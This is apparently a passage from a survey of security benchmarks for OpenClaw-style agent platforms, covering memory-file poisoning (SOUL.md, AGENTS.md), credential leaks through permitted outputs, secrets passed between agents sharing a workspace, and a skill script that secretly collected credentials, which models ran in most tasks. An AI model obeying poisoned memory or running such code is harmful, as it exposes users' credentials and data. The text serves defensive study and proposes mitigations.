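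The two benchmarks gave very different results for SeClaw's protection of memory. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks on memory and settings succeeded 61.7% of the time in SafeClawArena. In the newer benchmark, which tests five kinds of persistent files, the rates were 16.7% and 13.3% for the two stages. The benchmarks use different attacks and may have tested different versions of SeClaw. Until someone runs both sets of attacks on the same installation, operators shouldn't rely on the lower figures.

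Defences can disrupt legitimate work less than this. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack fell only from 93% to 89% when the defences were on.

### Gaps that recur

Memory is a weak point in all three benchmarks. In ActBench, the average score for memory attacks ranged from 0.24 to 0.98 depending on the harness, where 1 means the attack fully succeeded. The harness can therefore make a large difference, even with a model as compliant as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li and colleagues found that `SOUL.md`, which describes the agent's character, was the easiest file to poison on average, while agents were most likely to obey harmful text in `AGENTS.md`, which holds their standing instructions. An operator can make both files read-only for the agent. Ordinary memory has to stay writable, so it needs a different solution. *ZoneClaw* (2026)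 tests dividing memory into zones to separate outside text from the notes that the agent treats as authoritative.

Credentials also leak through outputs the agent is permitted to produce. In the Google document task, the user asked for both the document and the email, so a rule that allows or denies each action would have no basis for blocking either. The check has to inspect the content and remove the secret, as data-loss prevention software does for company email. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), attempts to obtain credentials from a variant called QClaw succeeded 85.7% of the time, and attempts to send data out succeeded 80% of the time. A credential broker would prevent many such leaks, but none of the three platforms in SafeClawArena had one. As a quicker first step, Niu and colleagues recommend hiding secrets in log files as well as on the screen.

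Handoffs between agents have been tested much less. Ten SafeClawArena tasks involve agents that share a workspace. One agent reviews the full configuration for a legitimate reason and saves the result, and another reads that file when it starts and gets the passwords. The same could happen if the developer in the bug-report example had one agent read her project and another write the public summary. A rule against posting comments after reading secrets would not stop the second agent, which never opened the original file. Separate workspaces would help, as would a policy engine that passes the record of what was read from one agent to the next.

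Finally, none of the three platforms requires extensions to be signed. Niu and colleagues count signing as a defence against all of their extension attacks, but this overrates it, since a signature doesn't show that a skill is safe. Operators still have to limit what an installed extension can reach, even when they use a capable model. In 20 tasks on NemoClaw, the user asked the agent to run a script from a skill, and the script secretly collected credentials. Opus 4.6, the safest of the five models overall, ran the harmful code in 16 of the tasks, compared with eight for GPT-5.4. Because Opus was following the user's instructions, the protection had to come from checking the skill before installation or from a sandbox that kept the credentials out of the script's reach.
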